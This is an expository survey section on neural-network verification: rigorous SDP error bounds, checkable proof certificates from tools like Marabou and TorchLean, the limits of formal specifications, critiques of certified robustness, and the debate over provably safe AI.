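An SDP solver stops when its answer is nearly optimal and nearly satisfies the constraints. If it reports a minimum margin of 0.001, the true optimum of the relaxation could still be slightly negative. *Rigorous Error Bounds for the Optimal Value in Semidefinite Programming* (Jansson, Chaykin and Keil) traces such errors to rounding in ill-conditioned and degenerate problems. Deep networks can produce these problems because their relaxations may have no positive definite solution.

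As with low-rank solutions, the proof has to come from the multipliers. A solver's multipliers usually leave the dual's matrix $S$ with a slightly negative eigenvalue. The correction that Dathathri and colleagues and Chiu and Zhang build into their bounds works for any SDP solver. It lowers the bound by the size of that eigenvalue times the largest possible sum of the diagonal entries of $P$. If the network's values are rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, this sum is at most the number of rows in $P$. For the MNIST network whose $P$ has 1,135 rows, a smallest eigenvalue of −10⁻⁸ gives a correction of about 0.00001, so a margin of 0.001 stays positive.

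Routines that compute eigenvalues also make rounding errors, so the smallest eigenvalue needs a guaranteed lower bound. One way to get one is to pick a small number $s$ and factor $S + sI$ approximately as $LL^\top$. The exact product $LL^\top$ is PSD for any $L$ the computer returns, so if the absolute values in each row of $S + sI - LL^\top$ add up to at most δ, every eigenvalue of $S$ is at least −(s + δ). The computer can find a safe δ by rounding these sums upward.

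Jansson and colleagues report that such postprocessing often takes little time compared with solving the SDP. Jansson's software package VSDP accounts for all rounding errors in this step, so it gives a rigorous bound for a network evaluated in exact arithmetic. Rounding errors in the deployed network need a separate allowance, like Murray's.

### Proofs that another program can check

A mature verifier is a large program tuned for speed, and proving all of it correct is close to infeasible. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes the alternative, in which the verifier outputs a proof and a much simpler program checks it, so the user has to trust only the checker.

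A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. A proof of safety from Marabou is a tree in which each branching point is a case split and each leaf is a case the verifier has ruled out. The proof for the one-neuron network with a lead of $1.5 + x_1 - \max(0, x_1 + x_2)$ and inputs between −1 and 1 needs only two leaves to rule out a zero or negative lead.

- If the neuron is inactive, then $1.5 + x_1 \le 0$. Adding the input bound $-1 - x_1 \le 0$ gives 0.5 ≤ 0, which is impossible.
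- If it is active, then $1.5 - x_2 \le 0$. Adding $x_2 - 1 \le 0$ again gives 0.5 ≤ 0.

Each leaf stores the weights for adding up the inequalities, here 1 and 1. By the Farkas lemma, such weights exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) explains how Marabou builds them while it tightens its bounds.

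In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), the checker confirms that the tree starts from the right network and specification, then checks every leaf and every bound that the verifier derived. If rounding led the verifier to a false conclusion, the check fails at the affected leaf and the user gets a warning. If the conclusion is right and only the written proof is flawed, a slower, more precise solver can supply a new proof for that leaf.

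This approach has two weaknesses. The proof grows with the number of case splits, and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that it can use a lot of memory even for small networks. The checker can also be wrong. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's original checker itself uses floating-point arithmetic. Later work produced a checker that has been proved correct.

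An SDP certificate is much shorter than such a tree. The certificate for the network with 1,135 rows consists of about 2,100 multipliers, and the checker only has to rebuild $S$ and bound its smallest eigenvalue. Branch and bound can create hundreds of thousands of cases, and a written proof would need a separate bound for every leaf.

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) checks CROWN-style certificates in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. It also defines the network in Lean, because a verifier normally works on an exported copy that may differ from the original. If the copy pads the edges of an image differently, for example, the certificate is valid but applies to the wrong network. The proof does not cover the fast GPU code that runs the network.

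### Properties that nobody can write down

Besides being correct, a proof needs a specification. A ball around an image is a popular choice partly because it takes only one image, one radius and one inequality between scores to state.

"The model does not deceive its user" cannot be written as a condition on the network's variables, because deception depends on what is true, what the model represents as true and what the reader will conclude. "The model causes no harm" depends on events after the output has left the computer. One could train a second network to score harmfulness and prove that the score stays low, but the proof would only cover the score. It would still hold if the second network gave a harmful answer a low score.

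Even the easy specification doesn't cover some changes that a person would hardly notice. Shifting a picture by one pixel can change many of its values by large amounts, which takes it far outside any ball that verifiers can handle.

### Does certified robustness make a system secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in a position paper that certified robustness does not yet imply that a model is secure. They say certificates may amount to "security theater" if users mistake them for general protection.

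A certificate guarantees that a classifier's prediction won't change within a certain distance of the input, whether or not that prediction is correct. In research papers the true label is known, but a deployed system has only the input. An attacker who changes an image enough can move it so far into the wrong class that it also gets a certificate. Even a classifier that always gives the same answer would get a certificate for every input.

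They add that a published radius helps attackers, who can skip the area inside it when they search. Attackers may also use rotations or another measure of distance. Many certified radii are so small that changes invisible to people fall outside them. Users also get little help in choosing a method, because VNN-COMP does not compare bound-based verifiers with randomized smoothing or Lipschitz networks.

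The first argument is weaker if the attacker's changes really are limited. Suppose an attacker can change an input by at most ε, and the system certifies, at radius ε, the input it receives. The original input then lies inside the certified ball, where every input gets the same class. The attack therefore did not change the answer, although the answer may have been wrong from the start. Cullen and colleagues accept this. But the reasoning assumes a limit of ε, and few real attackers have to respect one.

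Cullen and colleagues also answer two objections to their position. The first is that partial protection is better than none. They agree, but fear that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other defenses. The second is that researchers write for specialists, who know the limits. They reply that others will eventually use these systems, and that even specialists need the limits spelled out. Both disagreements are about how people will behave once they have a certificate, not about the mathematics, and Cullen and colleagues offer no data on that behavior.

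### The dispute over provably safe AI

Some researchers hope for proofs about far more than image classifiers. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose that powerful AI should run only if it comes with a proof that it meets requirements set by people. They do not expect anyone to verify a giant network directly, so AI tools would extract what the network has learned, rewrite it as ordinary code, which is easier to reason about, and search for the proof. The AI that finds the proof need not be trustworthy, because a small program can check the proof. The rewriting is the uncertain step. The compact proofs of Gross and colleagues are an early attempt to use an understanding of how a network works to prove things about it, but only for tiny transformers.

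Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), including Tegmark and Omohundro, propose a more general scheme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three parts: a model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the AI meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of a bad outcome. The proof can also concern a simpler component, such as a plan or a small controller that a larger system produces.

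*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that proofs are about systems of symbols and apply to the physical world only as far as the symbols describe it. The threats people worry about most, such as engineered pandemics, involve biology that nobody can model in enough detail, and a proof would also require accurate data on the starting conditions. Dickson doubts that advances in AI will remove these obstacles in time.

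In 2026, AI systems found machine-checked proofs of famous open problems, which makes it more plausible that they could also find long safety proofs. But mathematicians had already stated those problems exactly. A safety proof also needs a specification of harm and an accurate model of the world, and a better search for proofs doesn't provide either.

Dalrymple and colleagues also make every guarantee relative to a world model, so the two sides are closer than the titles suggest. They disagree about how often a good enough model can exist. One can exist for a small controller because equations describe how the controlled system moves, as in the control problem that Fazlyab and colleagues solved with DeepSDP. A world model for a chatbot that gives medical advice would have to include the patient.
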